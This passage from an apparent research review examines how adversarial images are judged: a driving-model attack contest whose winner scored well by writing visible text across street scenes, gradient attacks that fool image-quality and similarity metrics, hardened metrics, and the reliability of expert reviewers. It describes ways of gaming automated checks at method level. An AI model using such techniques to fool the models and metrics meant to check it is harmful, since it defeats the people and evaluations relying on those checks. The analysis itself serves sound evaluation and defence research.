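The penalty was probably small because the similarity score measures roughly whether the scene has kept its content, and writing across a street leaves most of that content intact. A driver could look past the text and still answer most of the questions. The score did not measure non-suspiciousness, which the text destroys.

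The 0.998 for blur may be the more serious failure. If the blur hid the colour of a traffic light, people couldn't have answered a question about it either, and the model's wrong answer would not really be a mistake. The team did not report whether people could still answer the questions.

| Final place | Team | Change to the photographs | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MR-CAS | Visible text and local blur | 76.63 |
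| 2 | team_tong | Pixel changes of up to 32/255 | 75.93 |
| 3 | WZBC_AbeLiuXL | Pixel changes of up to 10/255 | 71.19 |
| 4 | JNU_AdvML | Pixel changes of up to 16/255 | 69.26 |
| 5 | team_hymeng | Visible text | 60.63 |

The top two were 0.70 points apart. The winner would have come second if its score had been 1% lower, and third if it had been just over 7% lower. A slightly heavier penalty for visible text would therefore have changed the result, unless it also lowered the rivals' scores. The runner-up's images probably had visible flaws too, since its pixel limit was twice the one at which Dai and colleagues found coloured speckle. The third-placed team made the smallest changes of the five, so it probably had the most to gain from human judges.

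Text did not guarantee a high place. The fifth-placed team also wrote on every view and described the result as a visible overlay, with text boxes covering 7.7% of each photograph on average. Unmodified photographs, which the team submitted as a check, scored 36.71, slightly more than the entry in twentieth place on the original leaderboard. The driving models get many questions wrong even without an attack, and the formula counts those errors as the attacker's successes. The definition by Fazlija and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from images that the victim model gets right.

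### Direct attacks on metrics

The contest entrants were trying to fool driving models, and the similarity score was only a constraint. *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead attacked quality metrics directly, testing four no-reference metrics on 12 photographs. The researchers made several altered versions of each photograph, some favouring a larger change in score and others a less visible change in the image. Fifteen people saw each version and its original for one second each and said whether the two looked different. Among the versions that people usually could not tell from the original, the researchers kept the one that changed the score most. All four metrics were vulnerable to these attacks.

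They also raised each metric's score as far as they could, without limiting the visible change. Predicted quality rose, but the images acquired "annoying distortions". An attack designer who tuned images to one of these metrics could therefore report better quality for images that looked worse.

*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) examined LPIPS and other full-reference metrics using 12,227 sets of three small images, each containing a reference and two distorted copies. Five viewers had all agreed on which copy was closer to the reference. The researchers altered that copy, changing each pixel value by less than 4/255, until the metric rated it as the more distant one. In a separate test, they changed only one pixel.

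| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Rankings reversed by small changes across the image | Rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |

The last two columns count only the cases in which the metric originally agreed with people. LPIPS agreed with people more often than SSIM did, but its rankings were much easier to reverse. DISTS, which also uses a neural network, resisted the small changes better than SSIM, so learned metrics are not all equally vulnerable.

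The one-pixel results are less alarming than they look because the images were only 64 by 64 pixels, and a single changed pixel can show up as a dot. The researchers also judged by eye whether their changes were visible, without asking viewers. Image size also matters for the other attack. On 256-by-256 images from a different collection, small changes reversed 73% of LPIPS's correct rankings but fewer than 4% of DISTS's.

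These tests made a good copy score worse, but someone promoting an ugly adversarial image wants a bad copy to score better. Ghildyal and Liu also tested this by altering the less similar copy, and LPIPS with AlexNet then rated it closer to the original than the other copy in 59.9% of cases. The altered copy only had to score better than another distorted image, which is easier than passing for the original. Even so, an attacker could use the same method to improve an image's LPIPS score without repairing the visible damage.

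Newer metrics have the same weakness. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma, 2026) examines underwater photographs, which lose red light, contrast and detail with depth. Many programs try to correct this, but no clean original exists for comparison, so researchers rank the results with no-reference metrics. For each of 150 scenes, the study compared the raw photograph's score with that of the enhanced version people rated highest.

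The researchers tested five general-purpose metrics, including a no-reference version of TOPIQ and a variant of CLIP-IQA. Before any attack, the raw photograph scored higher than the version people rated best in 13 to 86 of the 150 scenes, depending on the metric. The researchers then changed the raw photograph by at most 2/255, in ten small steps that raised its score. After that, it scored higher in all 150 scenes on all five metrics. They did not ask viewers whether the change was visible, but at that size it would be very hard to see.

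Metrics that don't use neural networks have the same problem. UCIQE, a common underwater metric, is a hand-written formula that adds up the spread of colours, the contrast and the saturation. Singh and colleagues asked 20 people to choose between raw photographs and edited versions. One edit increased the saturation, sharpness and local contrast 20 times over. It received only 1% of votes, but its UCIQE score was higher than the raw photograph's in all 32 cases. Adding strong noise received 9% of votes and also raised the score every time. Anyone with ordinary photo software could raise a UCIQE score in this way, perhaps without meaning to.

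RALI, one of the five attacked metrics, rarely scored an edit that people had rejected above the raw photograph. It still failed in all 150 scenes once the researchers calculated which tiny changes would raise its score. A metric can therefore handle obvious damage well and still be easy to manipulate with hidden changes.

### Metrics trained to resist attack

Hardened metrics are meant to fix the second weakness. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images. LipSim uses a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, so a small change to an image has a provably limited effect on the score. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, instead started from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. They retrained the part that turns a picture into features, φ, to minimise

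max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖², over all δ with no value larger than 4/255

Here φ₀ gives the features from the original, unhardened CLIP. Training searches for the small change δ that disturbs the features most, then adjusts the network so that the changed image's features stay close to those of the clean image. After training, the distance between two images' features serves as the metric.

Croce and colleagues tested the metrics on sets of three images, as Ghildyal and Liu had done, but altered the reference image by up to 4/255. The table gives the share of sets on which each metric agreed with people. Random guessing would give 50%.

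| Metric | Whole pictures, clean | Whole pictures, attacked | Distorted patches, clean | Distorted patches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (not hardened) | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, the version that best resisted attack on whole pictures | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP, further tuned on people's choices | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

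On whole pictures, robust CLIP loses little accuracy under attack and is almost as accurate as DreamSim on clean images. These pictures differ in things like pose, colour and the number of objects. The patches contain blur and other damage, which is closer to what an evaluator of adversarial images needs to measure. On the patches, even robust CLIP agrees with people only 30.2% of the time under attack, so an attacker can still reverse most of its rankings.

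This training keeps a metric's score stable when someone changes the pixels slightly. It doesn't train the metric to penalise obvious changes, such as added lines of text. A hardened metric that compares the content of whole pictures might still give a street scene covered in writing a high similarity score. Croce and colleagues attacked their metrics only with small, limited changes, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

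### Keeping the metric secret

An attacker cannot calculate the gradients of an unknown metric. Keeping the metric secret would also discourage the ordinary tuning that happens wherever a score affects a ranking. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) gives the example of a video-compression program with a setting that raises scores on VMAF, a video-quality metric, by sharpening the picture.

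None of the 25 defences tested for no-reference metrics worked in every scenario. One of the simplest is to mirror the image before scoring it. Attackers who didn't know about the mirroring shifted scores by an average of 9.8% of the metric's range, compared with 60.3% when there was no defence. Attackers who knew about it shifted scores by an average of 88.3%. Results varied widely between attacks and metrics, but the protection clearly depended on attackers not knowing about the mirroring.

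Rotating the image by a random angle worked better, limiting the shift to 10.7% against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 19.2% against those who did. However, it lowered the metrics' rank correlation with human ratings on unattacked images from 0.75 to 0.67.

For future driving contests, Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing separate scores for attack effect and similarity during practice, but hiding the test scenes, image processing and evaluation models used for the final ranking. Their own contest offers some support for this. One set of changes raised the runner-up's local test score from 65.7 to 84.2 but lowered its official score, which was measured on a hidden driving model, from 71.3 to 62.4. The team had tuned its attack too closely to the model it could study.

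Secrecy did less to protect the similarity score. MR-CAS never had access to the official version, but a rough substitute was enough to find a style of text that scored well. If similar metrics share a weakness, hiding which one the judges use does little to protect it. Teams could also learn from the leaderboard, since the final round allowed each of them two submissions a day for 20 days, or up to 40 official scores.

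Published research can't rely on secret metrics, because other researchers must be able to reproduce the scores. A weaker form of the same idea is to judge an attack by metrics that were not used to design it. For the attack by Nafi and colleagues, these include LPIPS and FID.

### Several scores at once

Using several scores helps if an image tuned for one gains nothing on the others. Zhang and colleagues found this in a 2022 study, where images that fooled one no-reference metric did not fool the other three.

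Later results are less reassuring because images made to fool one metric can also fool others. Ghildyal and Liu warped and altered images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested them on 18 other metrics and variants. Those metrics reversed between 10% and 43% of the rankings they had originally got right. The rate was highest for LPIPS with a different network and lowest for a metric related to SSIM that uses no network. In the underwater study, MUSIQ scored the raw photograph above the version people rated best in 33% of scenes. This rose to 61% after the raw photographs were altered by up to 8/255 to fool RALI, a different metric. Using several closely related metrics therefore gives less protection than one would expect from their number.

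Those attackers targeted one metric at a time. An attacker who knows all the metrics in use can optimise a weighted sum of their scores, although improving many scores at once is harder when the metrics respond to different properties of the image.

The evaluator also has to decide what to do when the scores disagree. Croce and colleagues faced a similar choice with two detectors of pornographic images, one of them based on robust CLIP. After an attack meant to make such images look safe, one detector caught 28.2% of them, the other caught 82.8%, and the two combined caught 91.0%. But the combination passed only 89.6% of ordinary safe images, while the detectors alone passed 98.2% and 92.2% respectively. Similarly, an evaluator who rejects an adversarial image whenever any score is poor would probably allow less cheating but reject more good images.

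In the driving contest, adding SSIM or LPIPS would probably have lowered the winner's score, because both compare the pictures region by region and the text changed many regions. A no-reference metric that favours sharp edges might not have penalised the text, and might even have given it a better score. The organisers suggest that driving systems use text recognition to find suspicious writing, and a contest could do the same. Such a check would stop the next team from using text, but not from finding another visible change that barely affects the scores. A person who looked at a few of the winning photographs would have noticed the writing without knowing to look for it.

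## Whether expert judgement by eye is reliable

Anyone can spot writing across a street scene, but subtler flaws, such as a smeared texture or a sky that is slightly too green, leave more room for opinion. An expert may reject images that would get past a guard or a moderator, or approve images that an ordinary viewer would find odd. Researchers have measured some of the causes of these errors for television pictures, photographs and medical scans. Hardly anyone has done so for adversarial images, so most of the evidence comes from those other fields.

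### Finding damage that isn't there

Reviewers who know an image is altered will search it for damage and may report some that doesn't exist. Sugito and Bertalmío (2020), in *Non-Experts or Experts?*, analysed a test in which 16 experts saw images beside their originals for ten seconds and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Most of the images were compressed, but 20 were identical to their originals and should have been rated 5. Only five of those 20 received a 5 from every expert. The lowest average for an identical pair was 4.63, so as many as six of the 16 experts saw damage in it. The best compressed image averaged higher, at 4.81.

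These errors are small, but a review of only altered images cannot measure them. Three researchers who report flaws in 10% of an attack's images might also have reported flaws in 10% of unaltered photographs.

### What an original on the screen changes

The staff who judged the 2021 contest saw each altered photograph next to its original. This tests whether the two look alike, whereas a guard or moderator has to decide whether a single picture looks suspicious. In the X-ray study by Wang and colleagues, radiologists judged synthetic images alone and then saw the ones they had missed beside real X-rays. The study shows how much the results of these two methods can differ. The published counts can be used to calculate a separate result for each of the four radiologists, here for the X-rays that a model had generated from real ones.

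| Radiologist's experience | Synthetic X-rays caught when shown alone | Missed ones picked out in pairs (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 43% | 98% |
| 16 years | 30% | 92% |
| 13 years | 51% | 71% |
| 4 years | 12% | 69% |

The radiologist with 16 years' experience missed 70% of the synthetic images at first, then picked out 92% of those shown in pairs. After correcting for guessing, this radiologist could tell real from synthetic in about 84% of the pairs. The signs were evidently visible in the first test too, but they weren't enough to make an X-ray seem false on its own. A panel that saw only pairs would have judged these images easy to spot, and a hospital relying on that judgement would have underestimated the danger.

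The radiologists knew that every pair contained a synthetic image and had seen that image once before, so the comparison X-ray doesn't fully explain their result. But the comparison X-ray came from a different patient, and comparing an altered image with its true source would presumably make the differences easier to find.

Seeing the original can also make reviewers too lenient. If a photograph was already blurred and badly lit, a reviewer who has seen the original knows the attack didn't cause those flaws, but one who sees only the altered version might take the blur for a sign of tampering.

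### Whether training sharpens the eye

BT.500, the United Nations telecommunications agency's standard for judging television pictures (ITU, 2023), defines an expert observer as someone with expertise in the artefacts that the system under test may introduce. By this definition, a radiologist who has never seen an attacked scan is not an expert, while a graduate student who produces such scans every day may be one.

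Experts of this kind seem to notice slightly more than non-experts. Sugito and Bertalmío compared the 16 experts with 22 non-experts who had rated 240 compressed images on the same scale. The non-experts unanimously rated the compression "imperceptible" in three images, while the experts did not unanimously give any image that rating. The difference is small, and it is weaker evidence because some experts also saw damage in pairs of identical images.

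The clearer difference was in consistency. The correlation between one expert's scores and the group's average ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.77 to 0.96 for non-experts. The best non-experts therefore matched their group more closely than any expert did, but the expert group had no poor judges. Screening can also remove poor judges from a non-expert group. When Sugito and Bertalmío kept only the 16 most consistent non-experts, the lowest correlation rose to 0.91. Entry checks such as SCOOTER's may provide some of the same benefit without experts.

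Training can also make people more forgiving. For *KonIQ-10k* (2019), a database of 10,073 rated photographs, researchers compared the average ratings of 11 professional photographers with those of crowd workers on 187 test images, each rated by at least 592 workers. For 73% of the images, the crowd's average fell within the photographers' margin of error. The typical gap was about 11 points on a 100-point scale. Having only 11 photographers would by itself produce a gap of nearly 7 points. Because such errors combine as squares, this leaves a real difference of opinion of roughly 9 points.

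Of the 27 images that the crowd rated clearly lower than the photographers did, 11 had a sharp subject against a blurred background. The photographers understood the blur as an artistic effect, but the crowd took it for a defect. The crowd's ratings are more useful for judging whether a member of the public would find a picture odd. Researchers who look at coloured speckle every day may similarly come to overlook it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

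Experts and lay viewers seem to look at different things in surgical video. In *Towards a Video Quality Assessment based Framework for Enhancement of Laparoscopic Videos* (2020), ten experts and 30 non-experts rated degraded recordings of keyhole operations, and the two groups' scores differed markedly for every type of distortion except defocus blur. In *Stereo Video Reconstruction Without Explicit Depth Maps for Endoscopic Surgery* (2021), experts disagreed with the majority of their own group 17% of the time, and non-experts 26%. The researchers suspected that the experts agreed more with one another because they attended to surgically relevant details. They concluded that lay viewers could not fully replace experts, but agreed with them well enough to guide day-to-day development.

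### Specialists looking for fakes

Knowing what an image should show helps little in telling whether it is real. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers judged real and synthetic CT scans and got 59.4% right. They recognised only 51.9% of the synthetic scans, no better than guessing. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, 15 specialists averaged 61.35% accuracy. Five radiologists who examined synthetic liver lesions for *Discovering Digital Tumor Signatures* scored 63.5%, within the range the researchers attributed to chance.

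Years of practice made little difference in most of these tests. Three groups of CT readers with different levels of experience scored 58.0%, 60.5% and 59.8%. In the study led by Mickael Tordjman, the radiologists had between 0 and 40 years' experience and their accuracy on ChatGPT's X-rays ranged from 58% to 92%, but RSNA reported no correlation between experience and accuracy. In Wang's study, the radiologist with four years' experience caught far fewer synthetic X-rays than the other three, but with so few readers, this could reflect personal caution. The radiologist with 13 years' experience also caught more than the two with longer careers.

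Specialisation seems to help more than experience. Musculoskeletal radiologists did significantly better than other radiologists in Tordjman's study. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a larger test in which 182 radiologists recognised 75% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. Experience again had no effect, but specialists in the relevant field were more accurate. Orthopaedic surgeons also scored higher than radiologists on the knee X-rays (65.25% against 59.40%), but only five surgeons took part and the gap could be chance.

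Familiarity with the artefacts themselves may matter most, which would support the ITU's definition. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine doctors judged synthetic heart images made by a kind of generator none of them had heard of. Their average accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, but it rose by about 20% on the second attempt. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised almost every image from CycleGAN, an older generator that leaves obvious traces. They mistook more than three-quarters of the images from diffusion models for real photographs or lightly edited ones.

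This expertise goes out of date. A reviewer who has learned to spot the patches left by one recolouring attack may have no advantage when judging images from an attack that redraws the scene. None of these medical tests used images made to fool a classifier, and most of the fakes were entirely synthetic, so the percentages don't apply to adversarial images. The tests do give reason to doubt that a specialist's approval means an image has no visible flaws.

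### Researchers who judge their own attacks

BT.500 rules out observers who have been directly involved in developing the system under test. In adversarial-image research, the developers of an attack are often the only people who judge its images. Ghildyal and Liu, for example, judged by eye whether their own one-pixel changes were visible. Developers want the attack to succeed, and they have usually looked at so many of its images that they can no longer see them as a newcomer would.

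Papers introducing such attacks generally called the results imperceptible, but the panels that Fazlija and colleagues recruited gave the attacks low ratings. This contrast is the best evidence that developers' bias matters, though it isn't a clean measure of that bias because the hardened victim model may have made the images cruder.

Developers also choose which images to print. Suppose only 2% of an attack's 1,000 images look natural. Those 20 are more than enough for a figure, and a reader who sees only the figure can't tell that the other 980 look unnatural.

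A random sample solves this problem, but a small one supports only a modest claim. Suppose reviewers look at 30 independently chosen images and notice nothing wrong with any of them. If a share p of all the attack's images is noticeable, the chance of drawing 30 clean-looking ones is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

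p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If reviewers examine a random sample of 30 adversarial images and notice no alterations, up to about 9.5% of all the images could still have noticeable ones, at 95% confidence. With a sample of five, the limit would be 45%. To lower it to 1%, reviewers would have to examine 299 images and notice nothing in any of them.

The 9.5% limit covers only flaws that these reviewers would notice. If they have just a 50% chance of spotting a flaw that the attacker's real audience would see, the limit doubles to 19%. The calculation is also invalid if someone picked the 30 images by hand.

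### Moving standards and vague scales

People judge a picture partly by comparison with the others they have just seen. This probably explains why SCOOTER's viewers rated real photographs lower beside subtle edits than beside obvious ones. A reviewer may rate a lightly speckled photograph as excellent after a series of garish recolourings, then later mark the same photograph down after a batch of subtle edits.

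Observers' ratings vary with the range of images in a session, so the ITU's BT.500 warns against reading most of them as absolute measures of quality. For its own field, it describes testing all candidate systems together under identical conditions as the most reliable way to rank them. It also recommends showing images in random order, repeating some to check that observers are consistent, starting with about five practice images whose scores do not count, and limiting sessions to half an hour. Research teams that look at their attack's images over several months follow none of these rules, and their idea of "natural" could easily change along with the attack. How much it changes is unknown, because nobody appears to have followed the same reviewers of adversarial images over time.

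Vague labels make the problem worse. According to Chen and colleagues, the middle of the quality scale in the 2021 contest was an image that "looks so so", a label one reviewer may give to an image that another would call "good". The ITU's 11-point scale for expert viewers is more precise. Its top mark is for imperceptible damage, and below that are five degrees of severity, from "slightly perceptible" to "severely annoying", each divided by whether the damage appears "somewhere" or "everywhere". That distinction would suit adversarial images well, because a single word such as "fair" could describe either a glaring flaw in one place, such as a garbled shop sign, or a mild one across the whole picture, such as a colour cast.

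An average score can also be high even when many viewers saw flaws. Sugito and Bertalmío found that when an image averaged 4.5 out of 5, only about 60% of viewers had given it a 5, and the other 40% had seen something wrong with it.

### Agreement between reviewers

A research team can at least check whether its reviewers agree. Cohen's kappa allows for chance agreement as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

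Kappa allows for agreement by chance, which matters when most answers are the same. If two reviewers each call 90% of images natural, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. For numerical ratings, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from chance.

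The intraclass correlation for the KonIQ-10k crowd was 0.46, even after the researchers had removed careless workers. A single rating is therefore a rather poor guide, and averages are better. If ρ is the intraclass correlation, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.46, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of 0.72, and the average of fifteen would have 0.93. The ITU sets a minimum of fifteen for a normal test. It allows fewer for exploratory work, but asks researchers to label such a study "informal". Almost every expert review of adversarial images has fewer than fifteen reviewers, so it would need that label.

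Probably only a minority of papers on adversarial images report kappa or an intraclass correlation, given how many basic details Fazlija and colleagues found missing from human studies of unrestricted attacks, but nobody seems to have counted. Chen and colleagues describe the contest's scoring without any measure of agreement. Ghosh and colleagues did report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for their medical panel. But Cohen's kappa compares two people and the panel had three, and the paper does not explain how it combined the three or which of the three rating scales the figure covers.

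Reviewers can agree and still all be wrong, particularly if they trained together or discussed the images. Low agreement is easier to interpret. The four radiologists in Wang's study had a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, of only 0.13 on synthetic X-rays generated from real ones, so the images a hospital caught would have depended heavily on which radiologist was on duty.

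### What a majority vote hides

When reviewers disagree, the obvious solution is to take a vote, as the 2021 contest did to decide whether an image had kept its meaning. For detecting edits, a vote can be badly misleading. Suppose five reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing an edit. The chance that at least three of them notice is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

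The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A majority vote would therefore pass 84% of the edited images as clean, although at least one reviewer would have noticed something in most of them.

The right figure depends on the setting. If one guard checks the image, it is the 30%. If hundreds of people see a post and any of them can report it, the chance that at least one person notices matters far more. A majority verdict is seldom relevant, because few attackers have to get past a committee that votes.

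Defenders of voting can reply that a single alarm is often false, as the X-ray study illustrates. If the four radiologists had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have caught about 83% of the synthetic images that a model had generated from real ones, while at least three would have caught only about 10%. But the radiologists also flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays. At that rate, at least one of four independent readers would raise a false alarm on about 27% of real X-rays. The radiologists' low kappa suggests that their mistakes were close to independent, although any tendency to agree would bring the 83% and 10% figures closer together.

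It is better to report the share of reviewers who noticed something, separately for altered and unaltered images, than to report only that the images look "natural". Readers can use those shares to work out how likely one guard, a committee or a large audience is to notice something, which they can't do from the verdict alone.

### The case for keeping experts

Someone who relies on expert judgement could object that a formal panel is too slow for everyday work. The ITU's BT.500 allows for this with a procedure for expert viewers, for use when there is no time or money for a full test. It needs only nine people and a quiet room. Each expert sees the undamaged video first, then two damaged versions in random order, and scores both on an 11-point scale.

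The ITU reports two trials of this procedure at a meeting of video-compression specialists, with 30 and 32 experts. The rankings from nine experts were very similar to those from 18, although a few neighbouring items changed places. If the nine were among the 18, that overlap may explain part of the similarity. The ITU still limits the procedure to preliminary rankings and says it cannot replace a formal test.

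Experts are also more useful for rejecting an attack than for approving one. If a single reviewer finds a line of text across a photograph, the image is conspicuous, and anyone can confirm this by looking. Finding no flaw in thirty images is much weaker evidence that an attack is inconspicuous, given the 9.5% limit. A research team can therefore fairly safely discard bad versions of an attack by eye, but it needs stronger evidence to tell readers that the final version looks natural.

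### A fairer expert panel

Most of the remedies take little effort. Software can draw 30 altered images at random and mix them with 30 unaltered ones, which shows how often reviewers wrongly flag an unaltered image. The reviewers should not know which images are which, or how many of each there are. The proportions also matter. In Wang's study, 80% of the images were synthetic, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected how readily the radiologists flagged an image as synthetic.

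Even when the labels are hidden, something other than visual quality can give the answer away. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) asked 177 crowd workers, 3,803 artists and 13 expert artists to tell human art from AI-generated images. The researchers cropped out artists' signatures, with permission, and cut every picture to a square because the AI-generated ones were square. They also discarded answers about pictures that a participant had seen before. Similarly, if an adversarial attack saves its results at a lower resolution than the originals, a reviewer who notices this can score perfectly without seeing any visual flaw.

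Reviewers who did not work on the attack should first rate how suspicious each image looks, without seeing the original or discussing the image with each other. Each level of the rating scale should have a written description. Once these ratings are final, the researchers can show the originals and ask how much each image has changed. Showing the originals earlier would bias the suspicion ratings. At ten seconds per image, the first stage takes each reviewer ten minutes for 60 images.

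Publishing all the sampled images and the individual scores would let readers check the result. Another team could also show the same images to a new panel years later, when people may have become better at spotting a particular kind of damage.

Experts' time is best spent on questions only they can answer, such as whether a scan is still fit for diagnosis or whether a recoloured bird now looks like another species. A panel of ordinary viewers can judge more directly whether a hurried moderator would find a holiday photograph odd, since radiologists and ornithologists have no special authority on that question.
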